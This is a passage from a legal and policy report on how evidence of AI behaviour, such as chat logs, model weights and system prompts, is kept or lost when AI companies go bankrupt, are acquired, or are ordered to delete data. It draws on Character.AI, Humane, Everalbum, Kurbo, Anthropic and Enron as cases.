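1. Publish a notice in a newspaper that the trustee will destroy any records that patients, or in some cases insurers, do not claim within 365 days.
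2. During the first 180 days, try to contact each patient and the appropriate insurer directly by mail.
3. At the end of the year, write to each appropriate federal agency and ask it to take the unclaimed records. No agency has to accept.
4. If none does, destroy the records so that nobody can recover them.

The estate pays the costs as a bankruptcy expense, before it pays ordinary creditors. Character.AI would not qualify as a health care business, even though some of its characters posed as therapists and doctors, because the code defines one as a business mainly engaged in offering the public real diagnosis or treatment.

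Section 351 treats an abandoned record as a matter for the person it describes, and its main safeguard is time. A full year must pass before anything is destroyed. The Character.AI sale, by comparison, is due to close 80 days after the company filed. But copying the rule word for word would not preserve much evidence of AI behavior, as a comparison of its parts shows:

| Part of section 351 | What a rule for AI records would need |
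|---|---|
| Applies when the estate can't afford storage that the law requires | A trigger that covers every sale, shutdown or abandonment, since few laws require AI companies to store logs or weights |
| Patients and insurers can claim records | A right for users to claim their own chats, and a separate route for weights, system prompts and test results, which describe no particular person |
| Federal agencies may accept the records | A named custodian that has to accept them and can protect weights from theft |
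| The trustee destroys what nobody claims | Storage under seal for a fixed period, with destruction only afterwards |
| The estate pays ahead of ordinary creditors | The same priority, and money set aside earlier in case the estate is empty |

The change to the default matters most. The heart patient's family suspects the chatbot only after three years, so a notice in the first year would reach them before they knew they had a reason to respond. The rule would also have to cover copies. A buyer could take the records and run the business, provided that the custodian first received a complete set, with hashes (short fingerprints of the files) to show later that nobody had changed them.

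Creditors could fairly object to paying for a sealed archive, especially since some of them may be families that the company harmed. The archive would also put privacy at risk, because it would hold children's most intimate conversations for years after the service closed, and a single breach could expose them. For these reasons, the archive might be limited to every model version, prompt and test, the chats that relate to a flagged user, a complaint or a known investigation, and a random sample of the remaining chats. The sample would let researchers estimate how often a kind of harm occurred, but it would probably miss a conversation that a particular family needs.

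### When a UK liquidator may destroy records

In England and Wales, the Insolvency Act 1986 gives a liquidator, the person who winds up a company, strong powers to collect its records. Directors and staff must cooperate, and a court can order anyone who holds the company's papers to produce them. Suppliers usually can't withhold the company's records as security for an unpaid bill. A data storage provider can't require payment of old debts before it continues its service, although it can ask the liquidator to guarantee payment of new charges.

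The rules on destruction are much looser. Under regulation 16 of the Insolvency Regulations 1994, they depend on how the liquidation began. If a court ordered it, the liquidator may sell or destroy the company's records at any time with the authorization of the official receiver, a government official. An official receiver acting as the liquidator doesn't need permission. If the shareholders started it, the liquidation is voluntary, which is also the usual route for insolvent companies. The last liquidator may then destroy the records one year after the company is dissolved.

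The regulation does not distinguish invoices from model weights. It doesn't require the liquidator to notify the people the records concern or to offer the records to an archive. The official receiver could refuse authorization because the records are needed for an investigation, but the regulation sets no criteria for that decision.

Data-protection law may lead a liquidator to dispose of records sooner. In a 2013 case about Southern Pacific Personal Loans, a failed lender, the liquidators were spending heavily on answering former borrowers' requests for their data. The High Court held that the company could dispose of data on repaid loans, as long as the liquidators kept enough to deal with outstanding requests and with claims in the liquidation. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company's liquidators would have to keep the chats of users who had already complained but could dispose of the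 rest.

Under the Companies Act 2006, a person with an injury claim can ask a court to restore a dissolved company to the register at any time, even decades later, and the court can agree if the claim itself is not out of time. But the last liquidator may lawfully destroy the company's logs a year after it is dissolved. A family that has a British chatbot company restored in order to sue it, perhaps to reach its insurer, could therefore find that the logs no longer exist.

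## Acquisitions, license-and-hire deals and product shutdowns

Many failing AI companies avoid liquidation because a larger company buys them, or hires their best people and licenses their technology. Usually no judge reviews such a deal, so what happens to the records depends on how the parties structure it and what their contract requires.

### Who gets the records, and who must keep them

| Deal | Who holds the records afterwards | Who must preserve evidence | Usual weak point |
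|---|---|---|---|
| Merger or share purchase | The buyer, through the company it now owns | The acquired company, or the one it merged into | Records disappear as the buyer combines systems |
| Purchase of selected assets | Buyer and seller, as the contract divides them | The seller, and the buyer if it expects lawsuits of its own | The party with the duty may no longer run the servers |
| License-and-hire deal | The original company, though the licensee may have copies of models | The original company, and the licensee if it expects lawsuits | The people who can explain the records leave |
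| Purchase followed by closure | The buyer, or what remains of the seller | Depends on whether the buyer took shares or assets | Nobody uses the records any more |

When a company's shares are sold, it remains the same legal person, with the same lawsuits and litigation holds. If it merges into another company, Delaware law transfers its property, debts and duties to the surviving company. A merger doesn't end a duty to preserve chat logs, although the new managers may not know about it.

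A buyer of selected assets normally takes on only the liabilities it agrees to. Courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is really the old business under a new name. Otherwise, the seller must still preserve the logs after giving up the servers that hold them, as could happen in the Character.AI sale. It then needs its own copy of the logs or a contractual right to access them.

A company also can't sell records it never had. In their work on AI companies in bankruptcy, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues note that a start-up may own only its adjustments to another developer's model, or may only have access to that model through an API. A buyer of a start-up with only API access gets prompts and perhaps logs, but has to ask the developer for the weights.

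### The clauses that matter

What happens to the records in a sale depends mostly on three parts of the purchase contract. The list of assets determines which records go to the buyer, a retention clause sets how long the buyer must keep them, and an access clause sets who may see them.

Asset purchase agreements that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission commonly require the buyer to keep the business's old books and records for five to seven years after closing. The seller can inspect and copy them on reasonable notice, typically to deal with taxes or legal claims. Some agreements let the buyer destroy records earlier if it first offers them to the seller.

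These clauses suit accounts and contracts better than AI records. "Books and records" might include inference logs, but reading the phrase to cover a retired model's weights is a stretch. The right of access also belongs to the seller, not to an injured user or a researcher. It can still help a plaintiff indirectly, because US courts generally treat documents that a party has a legal right to obtain as under that party's control. But if the seller dissolves a year after the sale, there may be nobody left to enforce the clause or to take the records when the buyer wants to get rid of them.

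If the heart patient's chatbot had been transferred this way, the family would want the contract to name the logs, dated system prompts and old model versions. A seven-year retention period would then cover the three years that passed before they became suspicious.

### Google and Character.AI

On August 2, 2024, Character Technologies announced that Google would receive a non-exclusive license to its language model technology. Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google, wrote that founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas would return to Google with some of the research team. Siegler (2026) puts the price at $2.7 billion in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*. About 30 of roughly 130 employees moved to Google, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

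The company kept its users and its legal exposure. Reuters reported in *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* that its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. EM360Tech quotes him as saying, "We still own all of our technology, have almost all of our people". That may have been accurate, but the people who left included those who knew the most about the model's design. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026) alleges that each founder personally coded a substantial part of the model.

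The company then moved away from the models they had built. In its announcement, quoted in Neowin's *Character.AI's founders to rejoin Google but chatbot firm will also get funding*, it kept open the option of using outside models. A later chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had used the service from April 2023 until his death in February 2024. The company had less and less use for the models from that period, which were central to Garcia's lawsuit.

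Google may have a second copy of Character.AI's models. EM360Tech describes a one-off license to the models as they stood at the time, and in The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand calls the deal "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal" to help Google improve its Gemini models. Such a license would presumably give Google code or weights, but not necessarily users' chats, the app's filters or the dated prompts. Google's copy might therefore show how the model tended to respond, but not the app's instructions to it.

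### Where the evidence was

By 2025, evidence about how Character.AI was designed was spread over several holders. Court filings attached to Garcia's *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) show where some of it was:

- **Character Technologies** had the chats. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read his last messages but she could not, because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets.
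- **The founders** had documents and memories. Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents by August 2025, and both men gave depositions (sworn testimony before trial).
- **Google** had the founders' employment records and its internal research on LaMDA, a chatbot model they had worked on there.
- **Cloud suppliers** may have had usage and billing records that could help date the training runs. Microsoft and Oracle provided most of the company's computing power until March 2023, and Google Cloud signed a contract that May.
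- **Andreessen Horowitz**, the lead investor in the 2023 funding round, had a partner on the board, and so probably had board papers.

The family got the founders' documents through a side dispute over jurisdiction. Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them. The family replied that the company was merely the founders' instrument, and that the founders had gone back to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". The judge allowed 90 days to gather evidence on this question. The family's next brief cited the Google license agreement, an investor pitch deck, both founders' depositions and spreadsheets of Sewell's chats. The public version redacts much of their contents, including how much Shazeer earned from the deal.

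A full merger might have given the government a copy of the planning documents, because companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust authorities in advance and submit internal papers about the deal. A non-exclusive license generally does not require this. According to the family's brief, the Justice Department later opened an antitrust investigation. That would give both companies a reason to keep documents about the deal, though not necessarily about the chatbot's safety.

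### How the court treated Google

Google said it had only a license from Character.AI and no ownership stake in the company, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson calling the two companies "entirely separate".

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida nevertheless refused to release Google from the case. It assumed that the family's allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, and made no findings of fact. On that basis, Google could be liable in two ways:

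- **As the maker of a component.** The family alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the model, and had supplied computing power without which the product couldn't exist. If the company had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public, this claim would have failed.
- **For aiding and abetting.** Google's own staff had researched the dangers of its chatbot models. The court thought this could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. It also noted that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs.

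Both theories concerned Google's alleged role before the 2024 license, so the ruling doesn't establish that a company inherits a start-up's liabilities, or its duty to preserve evidence, by licensing its technology and hiring its founders. Google had to preserve evidence because it was itself a defendant.

The family also alleged, without direct proof, that engineers had invented and first built the underlying model at Google. Shazeer swore that his team developed a new model after leaving, using his published research but no proprietary Google code or data. Early code histories and training records from both companies could probably have settled the question. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court could not yet consider what either company had done to fix known problems, and evidence about that might have changed the outcome.

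According to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc*, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the families' lawsuits in January 2026, four months before the Florida deadline for gathering evidence. As a result, none of this was tested at trial. Kentucky's suit names Character Technologies and both founders but not Google, so Kentucky would have to subpoena Google as a third party to get its records.

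### Inflection, Windsurf and xAI

Microsoft had made a similar deal in March 2024 with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It hired co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license. Inflection kept Pi and its users. That September, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring the team and licensing the technology together amounted to a merger, though it cleared the deal. The decision matters for evidence because an authority that can review a deal as a merger can demand documents about it.

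In July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase of the AI coding company Windsurf collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its research staff and licensed its technology, for a reported $2.4 billion. Three days later, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and the intellectual property. Anyone investigating how Windsurf's tool behaved that spring would probably have to ask Cognition for the logs and the former Windsurf staff at Google for an explanation.

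The takeover of xAI looks more like an ordinary acquisition. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in a share exchange in February 2026. According to press reports, the deal kept xAI as a subsidiary, partly to separate its liabilities from SpaceX. If so, xAI still has whatever preservation duties it had before. Those duties were substantial because regulators in California, Britain and the EU were already investigating sexualized images made with Grok.

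In his announcement, Musk focused on plans for data centers in orbit and did not address old logs or retired versions of Grok. If xAI's files move into SpaceX's systems, outside investigators might find it harder to get access to them, because SpaceX handles export-controlled rocket technology and has to restrict who can use those systems.

### Humane: ten days to save the data

Humane sold a wearable device called the AI Pin, which answered questions by voice. On February 18, 2025, HP agreed to pay $116 million for the company's software platform, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and many of its staff. HP didn't take over the AI Pin business. Humane told customers that the pins would stop connecting to its servers at noon Pacific time on February 28, and that it would then permanently delete customers' remaining data.

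Customers had ten days to download their photos, videos and notes. Those files might help someone prove that they had used the pin, but they wouldn't contain the model version or instructions that produced a harmful answer. A customer who was traveling or ill could easily miss the deadline, as could the family of a customer who had died.

Deleting data promptly protects people's privacy, and Humane at least told its customers the date. But one deadline covered all customer data, including any linked to a complaint.

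### Cruise: a closure after a misleading report

An investigation before a company closes can preserve evidence, as happened at Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

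California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of showing officials only the part of the video before its car dragged a pedestrian, and suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to play it all but that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The employees did not point out the dragging, and Cruise also left it out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

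A month later, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. In early 2025 it bought out the remaining shareholders, cut about half the staff and moved much of the rest to its own driver-assistance work. Cruise's records therefore seem to have stayed within GM. In October 2025, GM said it was using Cruise's technology, including AI models trained on five million driverless miles, to develop a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. GM has a commercial reason to keep the driving data, but less reason to keep superseded software or former employees' messages.

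The best public account of the crash is the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise published in January 2024, before the closure, along with an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The investigators had reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, which triggered the attempt to pull over. If GM deletes the underlying files, this explanation will survive, but outsiders will be able to check it against the original data only where regulators have kept copies.

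### Slower losses

Much of the damage happens accidentally after a deal. Suppose a buyer copies a chatbot's logs into its own database, which has no field for the model version. The conversations survive, but the record of which version produced them is lost. Or a log may identify the system prompt only as "version 212", and the text of that version may be lost when the buyer switches off an old tool to save money. The heart patient's family could then have the entire chat and still not know what the developer had instructed the model to do.

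Email can be lost even faster. If the buyer deletes messages after two years and applies that rule to imported mailboxes, older messages may be deleted as soon as they are imported. A litigation hold should prevent this, but only if the seller's lawyers tell the buyer's IT department which mailboxes it covers.

Staff departures make such gaps harder to notice. Google hired Character Technologies' founders in 2024, and in September 2026 Disney hired Anand, who took many of the technical staff with him, according to Siegler. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy weeks later. People who leave normally have to return their employer's confidential files, so their new employer gets their knowledge but should not get the documents. An investigator may have the right to question them, but years later they may not remember where a dataset was stored or why a filter was turned off.

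Their accounts can disappear within weeks. In Google Workspace, a common office system, administrators have 20 days to restore a deleted user. Amazon Web Services keeps the contents of a closed cloud account for 90 days, then deletes them. Garcia sued in October 2024, about eleven weeks after the founders left. If a company had deleted their email accounts in August under a 20-day rule, before it expected a lawsuit, the mail would have been gone by then, and the company would not necessarily have broken any duty to preserve it.

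## Privacy law and orders to delete data or models

Some evidence disappears because the law requires companies to destroy it. Privacy statutes limit how long a company may hold people's data, and regulators sometimes order a company to erase data it should not have used, along with any models it trained on that data. These rules protect the people the data describes, but those people may later need it to prove what happened to them.

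### What the GDPR lets a company keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers information about any identifiable living person, and therefore nearly every chat log. Under Article 5, a company may keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company that is unsure whether it may keep an old log has good reason to delete it.

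Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased when, for example, the company no longer needs it, they withdraw consent, or the company used it unlawfully. A company can refuse if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems will qualify once it applies, but an American litigation hold does not, because this exception covers only duties under European law.

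A company can also refuse to delete data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception clearly covers a chat that a user's lawyer has already written about, but it probably doesn't justify keeping everyone's chats in case somebody sues. The GDPR has a similar exception for sending data abroad, and the EU regulators' 2018 guidance on that exception excludes lawsuits that are merely possible.

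Another exception covers archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, and Article 5 relaxes the storage limit for the same purposes. The GDPR's preamble describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records, so an AI company can't qualify just by calling its servers an archive. The research category is broader, but a company can use it to refuse an erasure request only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one chat from a million seldom does, so a company might have to grant thousands of requests one by one, even if the combined deletions badly skewed the sample.

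These exceptions allow a company to keep data but do not require it to. Article 18 comes closer to a requirement, because if a company no longer needs someone's data but that person needs it for a legal claim, the person can make the company keep storing it and do almost nothing else with it. A person can also choose this restriction instead of erasure when the company has used their data unlawfully.

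If the heart patient lived in France, one letter could therefore stop the company from deleting the chat, as long as it arrived in time. The letter would have to come from the patient. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, so a bereaved family would have to rely on national law. The letter also wouldn't preserve that day's system prompt or the company's test results, because they are not the patient's personal data.

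### When European regulators can order a company to erase a model

In 2024 the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, what should happen to a model trained unlawfully on personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* leaves the choice to the national regulator, which can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

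Any such order must be proportionate. The regulator may consider the risk to the people in the data, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, the cost and technical difficulty, and whether retraining the model would solve the problem. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include whether anyone might need the model as evidence. A regulator can also order a company to erase personal data even if none of the people concerned has asked for it.

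The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, so the EDPB concluded that unlawful training should not affect such a model's later use. A model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by direct extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to demonstrate anonymity, not just assert it.

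If the model is not anonymous, another company that deploys it should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The buyer of a failed developer's model therefore has a reason to keep the provenance records, because without them it could hardly show that it had checked.

### What American deletion terms required

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further in practice. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had deceived users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The company settled in January 2021, and the FTC made the order final, unchanged, that May.

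The second case concerned Kurbo, a weight-management app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* describes marketing to children as young as eight and a $1.5 million penalty for collecting their data illegally. A court approved the order in March 2022.

These are the destruction terms in both orders and in Anthropic's settlement with book authors:

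| Case | What the company had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts | 30 days after the order |
| Everalbum | Face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) made without users' express consent | 90 days after the order |
| Everalbum | Any model or algorithm developed even partly from Ever users' biometric data | 90 days after the order |
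| WW/Kurbo | Children's data collected without proper notice and parental consent, unless parents agreed later | 30 days |
| WW/Kurbo | Any model or algorithm developed even partly from children's data | 90 days after the order |
| Anthropic | Book files downloaded from two pirate libraries, and copies made from them | 30 days after final judgment |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* lets Everalbum keep any of this material if a government agency requests it, or if a law, court order or other legal obligation requires it. The exception expressly covers the rules on safeguarding evidence in pending litigation. Everalbum must tell the FTC in detail what it is keeping and on what ground, and destroy the material within 30 days after the obligation ends.

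An agency can therefore have the models kept just by asking, but a user can't. If nobody had sued and Everalbum had no reason to expect a lawsuit, it had to destroy the models on schedule, even if a later plaintiff might have learned something from them.

Little is public about the models Everalbum deleted. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes how the advocacy group persuaded the FTC to publish the company's compliance report. In the report's only sentence on deletion, the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed that it had sent the FTC the required statements. The report doesn't identify the destroyed models or explain what they had been used for.

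The company also stated that none of the technology it sells was trained on the app's data. An outsider can no longer check this by comparing the old models with the new ones. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and there was no trial that might have put the facts on record. The order requires the company to keep customers' complaints for five years, so complaints about a model could remain on file after the model is deleted.

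The law firm Wiley quotes the Kurbo order's terms on models in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), and the lawyers Millar and Marshall give the shorter deadline for deleting personal data. The FTC tends to reuse its exception for legal proceedings, so the Kurbo order probably contains a similar one.

That order also limits future records. According to the FTC, the companies may not keep data on children under 13 for more than a year after a child last uses the app. If parents first connect a child's eating disorder with the app two years after that last use, the company will probably no longer have the child's data.

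Anthropic's duty to destroy data came from a private settlement. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires it to certify to the authors' lawyers that it has destroyed the pirated files, but existing duties to preserve evidence take priority. Anthropic may keep its scanned copies of the books and doesn't have to delete any models. One author asked for models to be deleted, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), rejected the request as beyond the scope of the settlement.

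In the agreement, Anthropic also stated that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The authors kept their right to sue over what the models write. An author who sues may want to test Anthropic's statement by comparing the pirated files with the training data, but the files may be gone by then.

Anthropic also has to keep records because of a separate copyright case over song lyrics. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reported in July that the company must save two random samples, one from before January 28 and one from the eight weeks after that date, plus records containing certain relevant terms. A developer can therefore be under orders to destroy material in its training collections while preserving its models' outputs.

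### The states' request in the Character.AI case

On November 20, 2026, the states asked for sensitive data, and models trained on it, to be excluded from the Character.AI sale. Jones identifies Everalbum and Kurbo as the precedents behind this request. The states say Character.AI's chats include sexual exchanges that characters drew children into, and conversations about self-harm with characters posing as therapists. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports their objection that nothing in the deal would limit the buyer's use of this material or make the buyer honor users' deletion requests.

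The request for the models may be very broad. The company discloses that it trains on users' interactions. It has promised to hold back accounts registered to minors, but the states argue that it probably misclassified many children as adults between 2022 and 2025, when it had no adequate age checks. If each of its models was trained on some of those children's chats, the buyer might get the brand and the app but none of the company's own models. The provenance records may be the only way to find out which models were trained on those chats, so someone needs to read the records before anyone destroys a model.

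Anything left out of the sale would stay with the estate. Kentucky, a member of the coalition, is also suing the company, partly over the company's alleged use of children's emotional disclosures to improve its model. If the request succeeds and the estate then erases the models to save money, Kentucky could lose evidence for its lawsuit.

### Why delete, and why not

Only deletion protects users without relying on someone to keep a promise. Character.AI's privacy policy told users that the company did not sell personal information for money, but their chats still went up for auction when it went bankrupt. Thieves can break into any archive, and a custodian can fail as easily as a start-up. A teenager who wrote about suicide to a chatbot that looked like a therapist did not agree to have those messages used as evidence in other people's lawsuits. If the company trained a model on the chats,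 the model may be able to reproduce parts of them, so deleting the chats alone may not be enough.

Orders to delete models are also meant to keep companies from profiting from unlawful data. In a statement quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), the FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, argued that violators should give up both the unlawful data and the algorithms they built from it. If they can keep the algorithms, a fine is just a cost of doing business. WW's revenue in 2021 was about $1.2 billion, so a $1.5 million fine alone would not have deterred it from keeping a valuable model.

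But deletion can also help the company at its victims' expense. If the company erases a girl's chats when she is 14, she can't show at 20 what a character told her to do. The company is rid of the most damaging evidence against it and can say a regulator ordered it to destroy everything. Without the model, nobody can estimate how many other children received similar replies.

Deleting a model may not remove the company's profit from unlawful data. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. If a company did this before receiving a deletion order, it would still benefit from the data through the new model, and destroying the old model would make that harder to prove.

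Most of the argument for deletion is against selling the chats, training on them, or running the model for money. The argument for preservation is that evidence would otherwise be lost, so banning use while requiring storage would satisfy much of both. The stored data could still leak, and any form of storage would go against the wishes of people who want their conversations gone.

### Sealed custody

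Under sealed custody, someone independent of the company holds an encrypted copy of the material, and nobody may open it without a court order. Article 18 of the GDPR and the exception in the Everalbum order are weaker versions, because they leave the material with the company. The custodian could split the decryption key among five people so that opening the archive would require any three of them, which would protect it against one careless or dishonest keyholder.

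A sealed archive keeps everything the heart patient's family would need, including the model. But to get access, the family would have to suspect the chatbot, learn that the archive exists and give a judge good grounds to open it. A researcher looking for a pattern that nobody has complained about has no lawsuit to bring, and could get access only if the original order provided for research. The seal can also protect users less than they expect, since a later court might open the archive for a purpose unrelated to AI.

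For models, sealed custody seems clearly better than immediate destruction. Either way, the company loses the benefit of the model because it can no longer sell or run it. The choice is less clear for chats, because a stolen chat archive would reveal everything children wrote, while a stolen model might reveal fragments.

### Removing names and details

The states doubt that chatbot conversations can be de-identified, meaning stripped of whatever connects them to a person. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their argument that a chat history may contain so much about someone's job, home and location that it makes "traditional methods of deidentification impossible in such cases".

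In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches. Months of conversation with a chatbot will usually contain far more personal information than a list of searches.

Removing more detail weakens the evidence, as it did with OpenAI's over-redacted chats. Without the heart condition and the name of the drug, the chatbot's advice to the patient looks harmless. The family also couldn't find the conversation unless someone kept a separate key linking it to the account, and under the GDPR, data with such a key is still personal data. De-identified chats are useful for counting how often a kind of reply occurs. They are safer under a court's protective order, like the one covering the 20 million ChatGPT logs, than on the open market.

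### Keeping a record of what was destroyed

A company could delete the content but keep hashes and provenance records. If the heart patient had saved a copy of the chat, a matching hash could show that it was the same text the company had stored. The family could use that match to rebut a claim that they had invented the conversation. Without a saved copy, the hash wouldn't help, because nobody can turn it back into the chat. A screenshot wouldn't match, and an exported file would match only if the company had computed the hash from that exact format.

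Hashes can also reveal messages, because anyone with the list can compute the hash of a short, common message such as "I want to die" and look for it. The custodian can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, but then has to perform every comparison.

Provenance records provide more information with less risk. For example, the court's list of 482,460 works in Anthropic's settlement, with authors, titles and registration numbers, will still show whose books were covered after Anthropic has destroyed the files. Everalbum's public report contains no such record. The FTC could have required a public inventory of the destroyed models, with their training dates, the number of users whose photos went into each, and the customers who had used them. This inventory would not have exposed anyone's face, but it also would not have shown how the models behaved.

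### Testing a model before destroying it

Both FTC orders allowed 90 days to destroy the models, which is enough time to run many tests. An independent evaluator could ask a chatbot due for deletion thousands of questions about medication, self-harm and sex, posing as both adults and children, and publish how often it gave dangerous replies. The evaluator could also try to extract personal data from the model. Under the EDPB's approach, the result might change the remedy, since regulators have much less reason to destroy an anonymous model.

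If a model gives no dangerous reply in n independent test runs, the true rate of dangerous replies is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand such runs are therefore compatible with a rate of about 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 dangerous replies if a million people asked the same question.

The larger problem is that the evaluator has to think of the questions in advance. Researchers built the replays of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking incident around one transcript, so no standard set of tests would have included them. If the evaluator had asked about a hundred drugs but not the one the heart patient was taking, the patient's family would get no answer.

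## Earlier corporate collapses and what happened to their records

Hardly any well-known AI companies went bankrupt before Character Technologies, so little is known about what happens to such a company's records. There is more to learn from the collapses of the energy trader Enron, the investment bank Lehman Brothers, the blood-testing company Theranos, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All five led to long investigations, and the investigators described what they found and, in some cases, what they could no longer find.

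### Enron: shredded audit papers and public emails

When Enron's finances began to deteriorate in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, held many of the papers that could explain its accounts. Andersen's retention policy required staff to keep one central file of final work papers for each client and to discard unnecessary drafts and notes. According to Mondaq, prosecutors later presented evidence that many employees didn't know about this policy and that the Enron team had followed it inconsistently.

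Andersen then began telling employees to comply with its document retention policy. It already knew that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was about to investigate and would want the papers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*. An estimated two tons of Enron papers were destroyed, according to Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics' *Thumbs Up To Document Retention Policies In Arthur Andersen*.

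Nobody can now say what was in the Enron documents that Arthur Andersen shredded. Any doubts the auditors had were more likely to appear in drafts and notes than in the final work papers, which record conclusions. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 and the firm collapsed. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong, as eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) explains. That left open whether the shredding was a cover-up or a badly timed cleanup of files. An AI company that suddenly began to enforce a neglected deletion schedule would raise the same question, and could erase far more in an afternoon.

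Enron's own records were better preserved because a regulator demanded them early. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began investigating the company and the western energy crisis in February 2002, two months after Enron filed for bankruptcy, according to FERC's chronology. The commission collected emails, trading databases, audio recordings and nearly 100,000 other documents.

FERC put much of this material online in March 2003. The emails contained Social Security numbers and details of employees' private lives, and on April 7 FERC withdrew data from public view. It ordered a review later that month and completed it in March 2004 with its *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility*.

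Meanwhile, computer scientists had obtained the emails and begun to clean them up. Carnegie Mellon University still hosts a version with about half a million messages from roughly 150 people, mostly senior managers. Researchers have used it to study spam, social networks in offices and how people write at work, and some developers have trained language models on it. The research collection was a side effect of FERC publishing the emails to show the public the basis of its investigation.

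The trading databases are harder to find, although they were probably better evidence of what Enron did in the market. FERC planned to host about 1.2 terabytes of them. beSpacific's *Terabytes of Enron data have quietly gone missing* describes databases of up to nearly 200 million rows that had vanished, and their custodians did not seem to know why. FERC told the public on its website to order copies of some of the data by emailing the contractor Lockheed Martin, but the email address it gave did not exist.

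FERC answered a records request by pointing to a page whose data was mostly hosted by another contractor, CACI (MuckRock, *Enron datasets*). FERC also lists some Enron datasets that people can order for a fee, so part of the collection may survive. The emails were much safer because universities and individual researchers had made their own copies.

### Lehman Brothers: one page in 10,000

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, with $691 billion in assets. It is still the largest company to do so in the United States. Its records were mostly intact, but there were too many for anyone to read. In *The Lehman Examination*, Valukas and Byman estimate its electronic documents alone at three petabytes, or about 350 billion pages.

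In January 2009 the bankruptcy judge appointed Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, as examiner. Byman was his chief of staff, so their article is an insiders' account. The judge gave them ten areas to investigate, from transfers in Lehman's last hours to why the bank had failed.

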